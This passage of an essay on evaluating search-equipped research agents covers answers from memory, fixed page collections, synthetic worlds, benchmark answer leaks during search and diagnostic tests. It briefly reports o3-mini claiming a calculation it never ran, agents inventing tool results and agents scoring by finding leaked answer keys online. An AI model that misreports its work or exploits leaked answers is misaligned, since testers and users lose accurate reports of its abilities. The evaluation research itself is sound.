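The last factor is the chance of being right without the evidence. It was 2.2% on Liu and Zhu's 366 questions, so leaving out the second term causes little error there. It was about 41% for Opus 5.5 on the well-known facts, so leaving out that term would cause a large error.

Memory could still play a large role despite the 2.2% figure. An agent that remembers the answer can put it in a query and will then usually find the document that confirms it, which the log records as a successful retrieval. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their test can't distinguish well-written queries from queries that draw on prior knowledge.

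### Questions too new to remember

One way to separate memory from search is to ask about things the model can't know from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from databases of news, films, games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes. The benchmark excludes famous events and any question that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

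The table shows scores with tools, averaged over four attempts. The last column gives each model's rank among the 11 on BrowseComp and then on the new questions.

| Model | BrowseComp | New questions | Drop in points | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 | 1 → 2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 | 3 → 3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 | 4 → 7 |
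| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 | 5 → 4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 | 6 → 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 | 7 → 5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 | 8 → 9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 | 9 → 11 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 | 10 → 10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 | 11 → 6 |

The paper's summary reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in the table range from 13.8 to 35.8 points. Only the two DeepSeek models lost less than 25.

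To check whether the new questions were harder, the team had people try both sets. Searchers who hadn't written any of the questions solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is the strongest part of the argument because it suggests that the agents had an advantage on BrowseComp that people didn't, and lost it on the new questions.

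But memory may not explain all of that advantage. Many websites treat people using an ordinary browser better than automated visitors. All the agents also used the same search service, which may cover pages from the last few weeks less well than older ones. If so, a person browsing from site to site could find recent pages more easily than an agent that depends on search results. And if memory explained the whole drop, the model that could answer the most questions without tools should have lost the most. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered nearly twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions as GLM 5.1, but its drop was slightly smaller.

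Short searches are a more direct sign that agents answer from memory. On BrowseComp, agents answered a noticeable cluster of questions within very few rounds of searching, and this cluster largely disappeared on the new questions. An agent probably couldn't answer such obscure questions in one or two searches unless it already suspected the answer.

The change in rankings is weaker evidence than it looks. *LiveBrowseComp* measures it with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new questions. With only 11 models, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.93, so the difference between the two values may be due to chance. Most of the change in rankings also comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2. Recalculating the correlation from the scores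 in the table gives 0.77 with all 11 models and 0.92 without DeepSeek. The same three models lead on both BrowseComp and the new questions.

The new questions don't completely prevent answering from memory either, because only one clue has to be recent. One question starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of a similar flaw in another product (2020). A model may recall the older flaw and need to search only for the newer one. The questions will also become easier to answer from memory as later models are trained on the facts.

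### Is it a fault to start from a guess?

Many people would call it good research to start with a suspected answer and look for a source that could confirm or refute it. This is usually faster than reading whatever turns up. The method also suits BrowseComp, because its answers are easy to check. In its scoring, *Demystifying deep search* (2025) gives credit for combining part of a search with remembered facts, which it treats as a legitimate form of reasoning.

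An early guess helped on one question in Liu and Zhu's runs and hurt on another. On the first, GLM 5.1 settled early on the people involved, checked them, and identified the author it needed in 19 rounds. Kimi K2.6 tried one new idea after another for 90 rounds and never found the author. The second question asked for the state bird of an unnamed US state. GLM 5.1 misread a clue, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and explained away everything that didn't fit. Kimi K2.6 went through the possible states one by one and correctly reached Idaho. Across all 830 questions, GLM 5.1 was right and Kimi K2.6 wrong on 109, and the reverse was true on 68, so neither style is always better.

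An agent that starts with a wrong guess may keep it despite what it finds. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents a wrong hypothesis before they searched a collection that supported the right and wrong answers equally. Accuracy fell by up to 43.5 points, mostly because agents confidently gave the wrong answer. The drop varied a lot between models, and some of the hypotheses came from the user, so deference may explain part of it. Telling agents to look for opposing evidence didn't reliably help, even when they opened more of it.

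A bad guess can also affect what the agent searches for. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes this from misreading evidence the agent already has. An agent that searches only for evidence that supports its guess may never retrieve the page that would have corrected it, and someone reading the log later would blame the search engine.

Answers from memory still confound some claims, including claims about search skill, as MiniMax and DeepSeek show. A customer may be happy with a remembered answer that the agent has checked, but the score overstates how well the product answers questions about last week's news or a company's private files, which were not in the model's training data.

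Memory probably distorts comparisons of search tools too. A query that already contains the answer is easy for almost any search engine, so an agent with a good memory will tend to make a poor search tool look better than it is. A question that a model could answer without evidence is also a weak test of whether it draws sound conclusions from evidence.

### Judging the process as well as the answer

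If the final answer doesn't show how the agent reached it, a tester can also grade the agent's steps. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, propose giving each question a checklist of steps that the agent should take. Another language model reads the full record of the run and marks each step yes or no. The compliance score is the percentage of yes answers, with more weight on the most important steps. A checklist might penalize an agent for recalling a critical fact that it should have looked up, but not for recalling a web address.

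Gritta and colleagues tried this on 15 GAIA questions and five new ones. One of the new questions asks how many points drivers over 28 scored in a particular Formula 1 race.

| Model | Compliance score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | Wrong |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Right |
| o3-mini | 25 | Wrong |

GPT-4.1-mini took nearly every step and then picked the wrong drivers. o3-mini skipped the race calendar, named the wrong race and reported a calculation it had not run. Both failures would get the same accuracy score.

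GPT-4.1 lost points only because it added up the total itself instead of using a code tool. That penalty is debatable, and it shows how much the score depends on who writes the list. A strict list can penalize a sensible shortcut or an unexpected route. Experts also have to spend time writing the lists, and 20 questions are too few to show how well the method works in general.

Process checks are good at catching an agent that never searched or that invented a tool result, but less good at catching one that searched to confirm a guess, because the tester can see a guess only if the model wrote it down. A model that recalls the answer without writing it down and then makes all the expected searches would pass every check.

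## Does testing on a fixed collection of pages solve the problem?

A fixed collection of saved pages solves part of the problem. The pages come from the tester's own database, so no website can block the agent, and agents in Frankfurt and Virginia read the same text. If the tester also fixes the ranking method, the same query will return the same results next year.

Other confounds remain, because an agent can still answer from memory and the choice of retriever still affects its results, as it did on BrowseComp-Plus. A fixed collection also has its own faults, since it may lack the page with the answer, is much smaller than the web, and contains facts that go out of date.

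Blocking can still affect a fixed collection, because somebody has to download the pages first. Two of the collections below draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Research Bench* that the archive lacks most news sources because they block its crawler. Every agent misses the same pages, so comparisons between agents are still fair, but they may all fail a question about current events because the pages needed to answer it are missing.

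### RetroSearch: saved pages, live rankings

Deep Research Bench, FutureSearch's benchmark, has 89 analyst tasks, such as finding the number of medical device recalls or tracing a claim to its original source. Bosse and colleagues built RetroSearch, a search environment of saved pages, so that they could repeat these tasks after the web had changed. The median number of pages saved per task ranged from about 10,000 to 111,000, depending on the type of task.

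When an agent searches, RetroSearch does the following:

1. It sends the query to a live Google search service.
2. It looks for a saved copy of each result in its own database and in archives such as Common Crawl.
3. It removes the results that have no saved copy.
4. A language model writes a new snippet from the start of each saved page.
5. The agent receives the list in the usual Google format.

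The pages are therefore fixed but the rankings are not. If Google changes its ranking, or the search service fails, the test changes too.

Bosse and colleagues ran 11 agents on both the live web and the saved pages. Scores run from 0 to 1, and they estimate that a perfect agent would get about 0.8 because the marking is imperfect.

| Model | Live web | Saved pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
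| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
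| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the 11 agents did worse on the saved pages, although no website could block them there. Missing pages probably hurt their performance more than blocked pages had on the live web, and the rewritten snippets may also have contributed. On the live web, the agents also had an unusually thorough fetch tool, which tried a browser, then a direct request, then a paid service for difficult sites. An agent with a weaker fetch tool might well do better on saved pages than on the live web.

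Bosse and colleagues conclude that the two settings rank the models comparably. The rank correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of scores supports this conclusion, but it is high mostly because of the wide gap between strong and weak models. Near the top, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from fourth to joint first, and the non-thinking Claude fell from third to fifth. With 89 tasks and two runs per agent, these changes could be due to chance. Testing on the saved pages can distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but it may rank two close models in either order.

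Using saved pages did not stop models from answering from memory. Each model also attempted the tasks without tools, and when the task was to estimate how likely a claim was to be true, the average score was 0.61 without tools and 0.62 with the live web. This problem may grow as the collection ages, because newer models will have learned about events that happened after the pages were saved.

Gaps in a fixed collection can lower or raise scores. Every agent fails if the page with the answer is missing, while the task becomes easier if misleading pages are missing. Bosse and colleagues consider the lack of misleading pages harder to avoid, because the person building the collection can predict how an agent would reach the right answer but not the many ways it could reach a wrong one. A better agent may also look for evidence on pages that nobody thought to save.

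### DeepResearchGym: fixed pages and fixed rankings

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the rankings fixed. Its free search service covers two public snapshots of the web, one with about 87 million English pages from 2022 and one with more than 180 million from late 2024. An embedding retriever ranks the pages, and anyone can inspect it or run a copy. The fetch tool returns the saved text of a page, so a grader that checks citations can read the same text the agent read. This avoids the false alarms in Zhang's test of citation checking.

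Ning and colleagues tested five research systems on 1,000 questions that people had typed into Bing. Each system ran once with its usual commercial search service and once with the 2022 snapshot. A language model extracted the key points from pages that the original searchers had clicked, then checked how many of those points each answer covered.

| System | Key points covered, commercial search | Key points covered, 2022 snapshot |
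|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9% | 42.8% |
| Search-o1 | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Search-R1 | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The systems rank in nearly the same order on the snapshot as they do with commercial search, and Ning and colleagues take this as evidence that the snapshot can stand in for commercial search. But most of the systems' scores are so far apart that almost any reasonable search engine would produce the same ranking. The two systems that were level when using commercial search, OpenDeepSearch and HuggingFace DeepSearch, finished nearly eight points apart on the snapshot.

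Four of the five systems covered more key points with the snapshot, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its search is better. The clicked pages that supplied the key points came from the same 2022 web collection, so the snapshot probably contains many of them, an advantage that a live search engine doesn't have.

Scores on individual questions were less stable than the averages. For the stronger systems, coverage of key points on a given question was fairly similar with both kinds of search. Citation scores matched poorly because different search results led the systems to make different claims and cite different pages. A tester investigating why an agent failed a question can't assume that it would also have failed on the live web.

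### How builders make a collection easier

A much smaller collection can make the search easier. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 100 tasks its own set of pages, averaging about 465 in the largest version. Every version contains all the supporting pages, plus misleading and irrelevant ones. The builders remove pages that failed to download and strip out menus and advertisements, so an agent never has to notice that it received a page of menus instead of an article. The misleading pages may still test its judgment.

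A saved search service can also return better results than a live one. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a small research model, DR-Rubric-8B, with both saved results and a live search service. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that mostly don't require a search, the model scored 54.3 both times. On two benchmarks that depend on search, it scored moderately lower with the live service. The paper attributes this to the saved service returning documents already chosen for their relevance.

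Saved pages therefore raised this model's scores, while RetroSearch lowered most of the scores in its comparison. A tester can't convert a fixed-collection score into a live one by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

### A world that no model can remember

No collection of real pages can stop a model from remembering their contents. *LiveBrowseComp* reduces the problem by using questions about very recent facts, but agents need the live web to find them. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses invented facts instead.

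The 1,608 questions put real names into made-up future events. One asks which club, Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund, got more playing time from under-21 players who moved between the two in the 2026/27 and 2027/28 seasons. The invented world has two such players. Ethan Graham plays 1,830 minutes for Dortmund and Milos Petrovic plays 540 for United, so the answer is Dortmund.

A language model replaces the search engine. It has the list of facts for each question and writes four news-style results for every query. If a query is for one of those facts, such as Graham's minutes, at least one result contains it. If a query is for several things at once, the results contain only vague commentary.

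Chen and colleagues tested models in three ways: with all the facts supplied and no searching, with search and advice on writing narrow queries, and with search alone.

| Model | Facts supplied | Search with advice | Search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0% | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0% | 44.2% | 38.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4% | 19.1% | 7.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.5% | 40.0% | 31.8% |

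MindWatcher scored highest with search alone, at 38.6%. GPT-5, which took only that version of the test, scored 33.2%. All eight models given the facts scored between 67% and 91%, so the questions are answerable. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents failed mostly because they collected too little evidence, often by stopping too early.

This is good evidence that a model can reason well over facts it would never have found. It is weaker evidence about searching the real web, because a real search engine often gives a useful answer to a broad query. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained for web research, scored less than half as much as Qwen3-30B-A3B (15.4%), the general model it was built from. Its training may have taught it habits that work on ordinary search engines but fail on this one. The highest scorer, MindWatcher, comes from the same team as the benchmark.

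Models can also guess the answers to questions about invented facts. On the hardest questions, GPT-5 found an average of 8.4% of the facts but answered 22.1% of the questions correctly. That average means it found every fact for at most 8.4% of the questions, so it gave most of its correct answers without the full evidence. Some facts may not have been necessary, and a guess has an even chance of being right when a question asks which of two clubs had more minutes.

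The invented world will age as well. Once models have learned about the real 2026/27 season, their memories may contradict the invented one.

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) runs a narrower test with invented articles. It puts a plausible but false article at the top of the search results to see whether the agent checks another source. Everything else stays the same, so a change in accuracy can be traced to that article. The paper presents this kind of test as a complement to evaluation on the real web.

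### When the agent finds the answer key

Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds the benchmark's own questions and answers online during the test. It is the main way live search inflates scores.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues ran three Perplexity agents on three benchmarks in May and June 2025 for their paper *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They flagged a question if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and AI models. The agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% in SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA.

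The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5). That is enough to reorder two models with close scores, but it can't explain why search roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's deep-research agent on that benchmark.

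The leak could also give Perplexity's agents an advantage over their competitors. When Han and colleagues tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their own search tools, the agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link.

Checking web addresses is a crude way to find leaks, because it misses copies on other sites and a page with the benchmark's name in its address may not show any answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish three kinds of leak: a search result that points to benchmark material, a page with the question but no answer, and a page with both. They looked for all three while Tongyi DeepResearch answered questions from six medical benchmarks.

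Only pages with both the question and the answer reliably helped. Tongyi found such pages for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions that exam-preparation sites have copied widely. On the other five benchmarks, the share was between 1% and 8%. In MedQA, which uses US medical licensing questions, Tongyi had the right answer 8% of the time just before finding a leaked answer and 90% of the time just after. The 8% is low partly because steps with no tentative answer counted as wrong.

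Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. The figure appears to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Tongyi scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the 77 for which no search result pointed to benchmark material. But those 77 may just have been harder. Tongyi found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers could have added at most two points to its score.

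The same comparison gives an implausible result for MedMCQA, where Tongyi scored higher on the questions without benchmark links (90.2%) than on the whole set (87.3%), even though the whole set included the questions with leaked answers. It is better to estimate how Tongyi would have scored without those answers. It was right on about 95% of the questions with a leaked answer and 84% of those where it saw only benchmark links. If it had scored 84% on both groups, its total would have been about 2.5 points lower.

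A high leak rate also does not always inflate scores by much. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer, while Step Deep Research did so for nine and Valyu for none. But Gemini scored 97% with search off and 99% with it on, so the leaks can have raised its score only slightly.

Valyu's clean result depended on the benchmark. Valyu seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, instead of the open web. When Wang and colleagues gave it questions written from PubMed articles, they counted leaks on well over half. Whether all of these are leaks is debatable, because a research agent should find the paper that answers a question.

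### A block list changes the score too

The usual remedy is a block list, like the one Anthropic uses for BrowseComp. The list is also part of the test's infrastructure, so two testers with different lists can get different scores from the same agent.

Han and colleagues tried a broader filter that removed pages published after each benchmark's release. Scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. The filter may have removed either leaks on other sites or legitimate evidence on newer pages, and we can't tell which from the scores. The filter also relied on publication dates, which some pages lack.

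A block list can easily be too broad. To find suspicious pages, Wang and colleagues flagged any address containing "github.com" or words such as "quiz", "question" or "test". That is a sensible way to choose pages to inspect, but blocking every page it flags could hide an ordinary medical page about a blood test.

A list that is too narrow misses new copies of the benchmark questions. Many benchmarks include a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers keep the questions out of training data and could also help a filter recognize a copy. But Han and colleagues found that some people had removed the marker before reposting the questions.

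Some tests depend on blocking certain pages. For about a quarter of the tasks in Deep Research Bench, somebody has already published the answer, and the harness hides that page so that the agent has to redo the analysis instead of just finding the result. FutureSearch had to leave these tasks out when it tested commercial products, because it couldn't control which pages those products read.

A fixed collection offers more control, because its builder can search the whole set for leaked questions before the test. A snapshot older than the benchmark also can't contain copies of it, but it can still contain the questions if they came from exam sites that were already online.

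### Which claims need which kind of test

A tester needs fixed pages and a fixed ranking method to claim that one model searches better than another. Otherwise, a different search engine or a blocked site could explain the difference. The same goes for claims that one retriever is better than another or that an agent has improved since last year. The newer agent's model may also contain more information from training, so even a perfectly preserved collection can't show that the agent's searching improved.

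Claims about a commercial product have to be tested on the live web. Companies rarely let testers replace their search services, which is why the two commercial systems in the DeepResearchGym study have no scores on the snapshot. A fixed collection also can't show how an agent handles blocked pages and outages, or whether it can find this week's news.

Some benchmarks now use both the live web and a fixed collection. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests commercial research products and also runs a range of models on a copy of English Wikipedia from July 2026, with the same workflow and budget for each. Differences in score within the Wikipedia group are evidence of differences between the models, but a gap between that group and the commercial products could also come from the search engine, the harness or the much smaller set of pages.

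A live test can keep some of the advantages of a fixed one if the tester saves what the agent saw. *LongSearchEval* (2026) includes the saved records of 1,600 runs, so others can check the grades and recalculate the scores without going back to the web. According to its documentation, the cited pages may later be changed, redirected, missing or blocked. Saved records can't replace a search engine for a new agent, which will write different queries and request pages that nobody saved.

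## Which baseline tests can separate tool faults from weak reasoning?

In both live tests and fixed collections, a wrong answer gets the same score whether the agent never received the right page or received it and misread it. A tester can often tell these apart by rerunning the same questions with one part of the set-up changed. The table lists the tests roughly from those needing the fewest resources to those needing the most. This order assumes someone has already labelled the documents containing the answers, which took more than 400 hours for BrowseComp-Plus.

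| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What it can reveal | Tried on deep-research agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool check | Known queries and pages replace the agent | Test machine, search tool, fetch tool | Outages, blocks, silent failures | Mainly a proposal |
| Closed-book run | No tools | Model, questions, grader | Answers from memory | Yes |
| Gold-evidence run | The model receives the documents | Model, questions, grader | Weak reading or reasoning | Yes |
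| Search swap | Search tool or retriever | Model, questions, fetch tool | A weak or faulty search tool | Yes |
| Evidence-blocked run | No supporting documents | Model, questions, search tool | What the agent does when search can't help | Yes |
| Second country | Network location | Model, tools, declared name, search region | Geo-blocking and localization | Mostly on agents that click through websites |
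| Person with the same tools | A person replaces the model | Test machine, search tool, fetch tool | Questions that nobody could answer with those tools | A proposal, since published comparisons gave people other tools |

### Checking the tools first

A tool check needs no language model, so it costs almost nothing. A script on the actual test machine sends queries that should return a known page, then fetches pages that should contain a known sentence. The script has to look for the sentence because a failed fetch can still return a success code. The pages should come from the kinds of site the questions depend on, since tools that work on software manuals may still fail on news or travel sites.

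If a fault affects a random share p of requests, the chance that n independent probes catch it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 5% of requests, 60 probes have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of detecting it. Detecting a fault that affects 1% of requests with the same probability would take 299 probes. Sixty probes without a failure are therefore good evidence against a fault rate of 5% or more, but an agent that makes hundreds of calls could still encounter a rarer fault.

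The formula fails if the probes aren't independent. Suppose the 60 pages come from only ten sites, each of which blocks either all requests or none. The script then has only ten chances to find a block, and the probability of catching a 5% fault drops to 40%. Testing one page from each of 60 sites is a much better check. The script should also send requests as fast as the agent will, because a service may answer slow requests but refuse a burst. It should run again after the test in case something broke during it.

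The calls should also be in the format the model uses. When Liu and Zhu ran Tongyi DeepResearch, it wrote its queries as a list, but their harness accepted only a single string and rejected 11.3% of its searches. The rejected calls also made Tongyi seem more repetitive. With them included, 4.8% of its queries were nearly identical to the one before, compared with 1.5% without them. A script that sent only well-formed queries would have missed this fault, and a reader of the log might easily have blamed the agent.

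Even a thorough check covers only the pages the tester thought of. It also can't show whether the agent will write good queries.

### Three scores for one model

The next two tests give two more scores to compare with the ordinary one:

- C is the model's accuracy in a closed-book run.
- T is its accuracy with tools, which is the score that developers usually publish.
- G is its accuracy in a gold-evidence run.

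T − C is the net gain from search. G − T is the loss before or during evidence finding. Blocked pages add to this loss, but so do poor search results, badly written queries and stopping too early.

Take two systems that both score 50%:

| System | C | T | G | T − C | G − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 90% | 10 points | 40 points |
| B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 40 points | 10 points |

Both systems score 50 points higher when given the evidence than they do closed-book. When they search for it themselves, System A gains 10 of those points and System B gains 40.

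System A uses evidence well but rarely gets it. The tester should check A's tools first and then its queries, because the three scores can't separate tool faults from bad queries. Most of A's 50% may also come from memory, so it could do much worse on questions about last week's news. System B already finds most of the evidence it can use. A perfect search tool would raise its score only to about 60%, so its main problem is probably reading or reasoning. A company about to buy a better search service should prefer A. B is probably the safer choice for a company that has to keep its present tools and ask about recent events.

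The comparison works only if all three runs use the same model, questions, grader and instructions about guessing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that instructs agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld answers even after finding the right information because they weren't sure it was enough. If the closed-book prompt encourages guessing and the search prompt forbids it, T − C will understate what search contributes.

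G − T is harder to interpret when the two scores come from different models. Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o the evidence for every BrowseComp-Plus question, and it answered 87.5% correctly, while their six agents averaged 59.5% with search. They describe the 28-point gap as a joint limit on retrieval and reading, since the model reading the evidence had also changed. The gap for gpt-oss-120b was 49.5 points, but this comparison doesn't show how many of those points gpt-oss-120b would have gained if given the evidence.

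### What the gold-evidence run leaves out

G isn't a strict ceiling on T. Not all of G − T comes from missing documents, because a gold-evidence run normally leaves out the irrelevant pages that an agent has to read through.

ByteDance's *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) measures how irrelevant documents affect a model's answers. Models answer scientific questions under four conditions: with the question alone, with the key concepts, with the relevant documents, and with those documents mixed with others on the same topic that don't help. The difference in scores between the last two conditions is the loss from irrelevant documents. Some models did worse with the mixed set than with no documents, so an agent can fail a question even if its search tool returned every page it needed. The same subtraction could be used to evaluate agents, but this benchmark doesn't test search tools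 because its models didn't search.

The program that passes the gold documents to the model can also lose some of the evidence. By default, the same benchmark's software cuts the middle out of any text longer than 30,000 characters. If the cut removes a fact the model needs, the model would fail because it lacked evidence the tester believed it had received.

Tool limits can also remove evidence from the ordinary run. Chen and colleagues found that for 86.5% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, the 512-token excerpt from at least one gold document contained the answer. For the other 13.5%, even a perfect retriever couldn't have shown the agent the answer through excerpts alone.

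A second gold-evidence run could isolate this kind of loss. The tester would fetch the gold pages with the agent's fetch tool and give the model whatever text it returned. If accuracy is 90% with clean copies and 75% with the fetched ones, the fetch tool is probably responsible for most of the difference. This variant is a proposal, though it needs no new labels.

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to the whole method. It is a benchmark of 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia, each with its answer on one official page. The researchers tested ten models with and without search, and gave models the official page to help find the cause of their failures. They also used the search records to sort failures into four kinds: not searching, not retrieving the page, not using it properly, and not understanding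 it.

Retrieval was blamed for 72.1% of the failures. That figure doesn't isolate tool faults, because an agent can also miss a page by writing a poor query. Some agents hardly used the search tool. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, searched on only 13.5% of the questions.

### Why totals can mislead

Suppose a model answers 80 of 200 questions correctly without tools and 100 with them. It seems to have gained 20 questions, but a count question by question may show something else:

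| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | 70 | 10 |
| **Wrong closed-book** | 30 | 90 |

With tools, the model correctly answered 30 questions it had missed without them, but missed 10 it had previously answered correctly. The same total scores with and without tools could come from 20 gains and no losses, or from 90 gains and 70 losses.

The ten questions that the model answered correctly closed-book but got wrong with tools are worth reading first. A misleading page may have led the model to drop a correct answer, or a failing tool may have used up its turns. Some of the ten losses will be due to chance, because a model can also change its answer between two closed-book runs. The tester should repeat the closed-book run to check. If about ten correct answers turn wrong in the repeat, chance alone may account for the losses.

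### Comparing two search tools

The results of a search swap fit the same kind of table, with one search tool in the rows and the other in the columns. McNemar's test uses only the questions that the agent gets right with one tool and wrong with the other, because questions with the same outcome under both don't help to choose between them.

Let b be the number of questions right only with the first tool and c the number right only with the second. If the tools are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to favour one tool as the other, like a fair coin. The test statistic is

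(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would come up by chance less than about 5% of the time. When b + c is small, below about 25, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

A difference of 20 questions between two tools' totals can be strong or weak evidence that the tools differ. If 30 questions favour one tool and 10 favour the other, the statistic is 20² / 40 = 10, which is strong evidence. If 90 favour one and 70 favour the other, it is 20² / 160 = 2.5, which is weak evidence.

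The same arithmetic applies to two agents that share a search tool. In Liu and Zhu's runs, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 disagreed on 177 questions, 109 in GLM's favour and 68 in Kimi's. The statistic is about 9.5, so their five-point difference in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.

Published swaps often omit the results for each question, and the test can't be run on totals alone. On GAIA, for example, the agent OpenHands-Versa solved 12 more tasks with Tavily than with Brave. By this formula, that gap is significant at the 5% level only if the two runs had different outcomes on 36 tasks or fewer, and that number can't be calculated from the two percentage scores.

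McNemar's test can't correct for an outage that hits only one tool's runs, so the tester should still alternate the tools question by question. Repeated runs of the same question aren't independent, so the tester should combine the results for each question before applying the test.

Even a clear result shows only that this agent did better with one tool than with the other. If both tools miss the same page, or the shared fetch tool can't open it, swapping the tools won't reveal the failure.

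### Three dearer tests

An evidence-blocked run needs a collection that the tester controls, with every supporting document labelled. It estimates how the agent would score if its search tool ran normally but found nothing useful. C is a poor substitute because the agents in *LiveBrowseComp* did worse with evidence blocked than with no tools. If an agent's ordinary score is close to its evidence-blocked score, either hardly any evidence is reaching it or it isn't using what it gets, but the run can't show which. If the labellers overlook a supporting page, the run won't block it, and an agent that finds the answer there would seem to have relied on memory.

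Comparing two countries is expensive because it takes at least three full runs, two from the first country to measure ordinary variation and one from the second. Kapoor and colleagues' runs of Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, cost more than $450 each on average at September 2025 prices.

Before paying for the full repeat, the tester can use a machine in the second country to fetch every address the agent requested in the first, then compare the text. If nearly all the pages match, the full repeat may not be worth the money. This cheaper check is also a proposal, and it misses pages that the agent would have found only from the second country.

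In the last test, a person answers the questions with the agent's tools, using the same search tool, reading only the text that the fetch tool returns, and keeping to the same limit on searches. If careful people fail a question this way but answer it with an ordinary browser, the tools are probably failing to return the evidence. If they succeed where the agent fails, the tools were good enough for that question, and the agent's searching or reasoning more likely caused the failure. Several people should try each question, since one person may happen to know the answer or give up early.

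Published comparisons don't separate tool faults from weak reasoning. In CIVI, five people averaged 92.7% on 150 questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3% on the same questions. But the people had unlimited time and could use any search engine, while each model searched through Exa and could retrieve at most ten pages. Liu and colleagues' results show that Gemini with this setup did worse than an attentive person with a browser, but not how much of the 15-point gap is due to the model itself.

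### What to record

All these tests compare groups of questions. To explain one wrong answer, somebody has to read the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and what its tools returned. A transcript can settle the cause only if the harness has saved enough:

- each query exactly as the model wrote it, including calls that the harness rejected
- the full list of search results with their snippets, and the search region
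- each address requested, the final address after any redirect, and the status codes from both the website and the fetch service
- the exact text that the model received, after the harness had cut or condensed it
- the time, the machine's location, and the name under which the agent requested pages
- the prompt, the model version, the reason the run ended, the full answer and the grader's verdict

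The model's name alone isn't enough, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice.

With such a record, the tester can work through a wrong answer in order:

1. Did the call reach the tool? If not, the model wrote a bad call or the harness rejected a reasonable one.
2. Did the tool return what the call requested? If a known page came back as a captcha or an empty shell, the fetch tool or the website is at fault.
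3. Did a page with the evidence appear in any search results? If not, this is a retrieval failure.
4. Did the agent open that page? If not, and the snippet didn't already contain the evidence, it chose the wrong page.
5. Did the text it received contain the evidence? If so, the error lies in reading, reasoning or grading.

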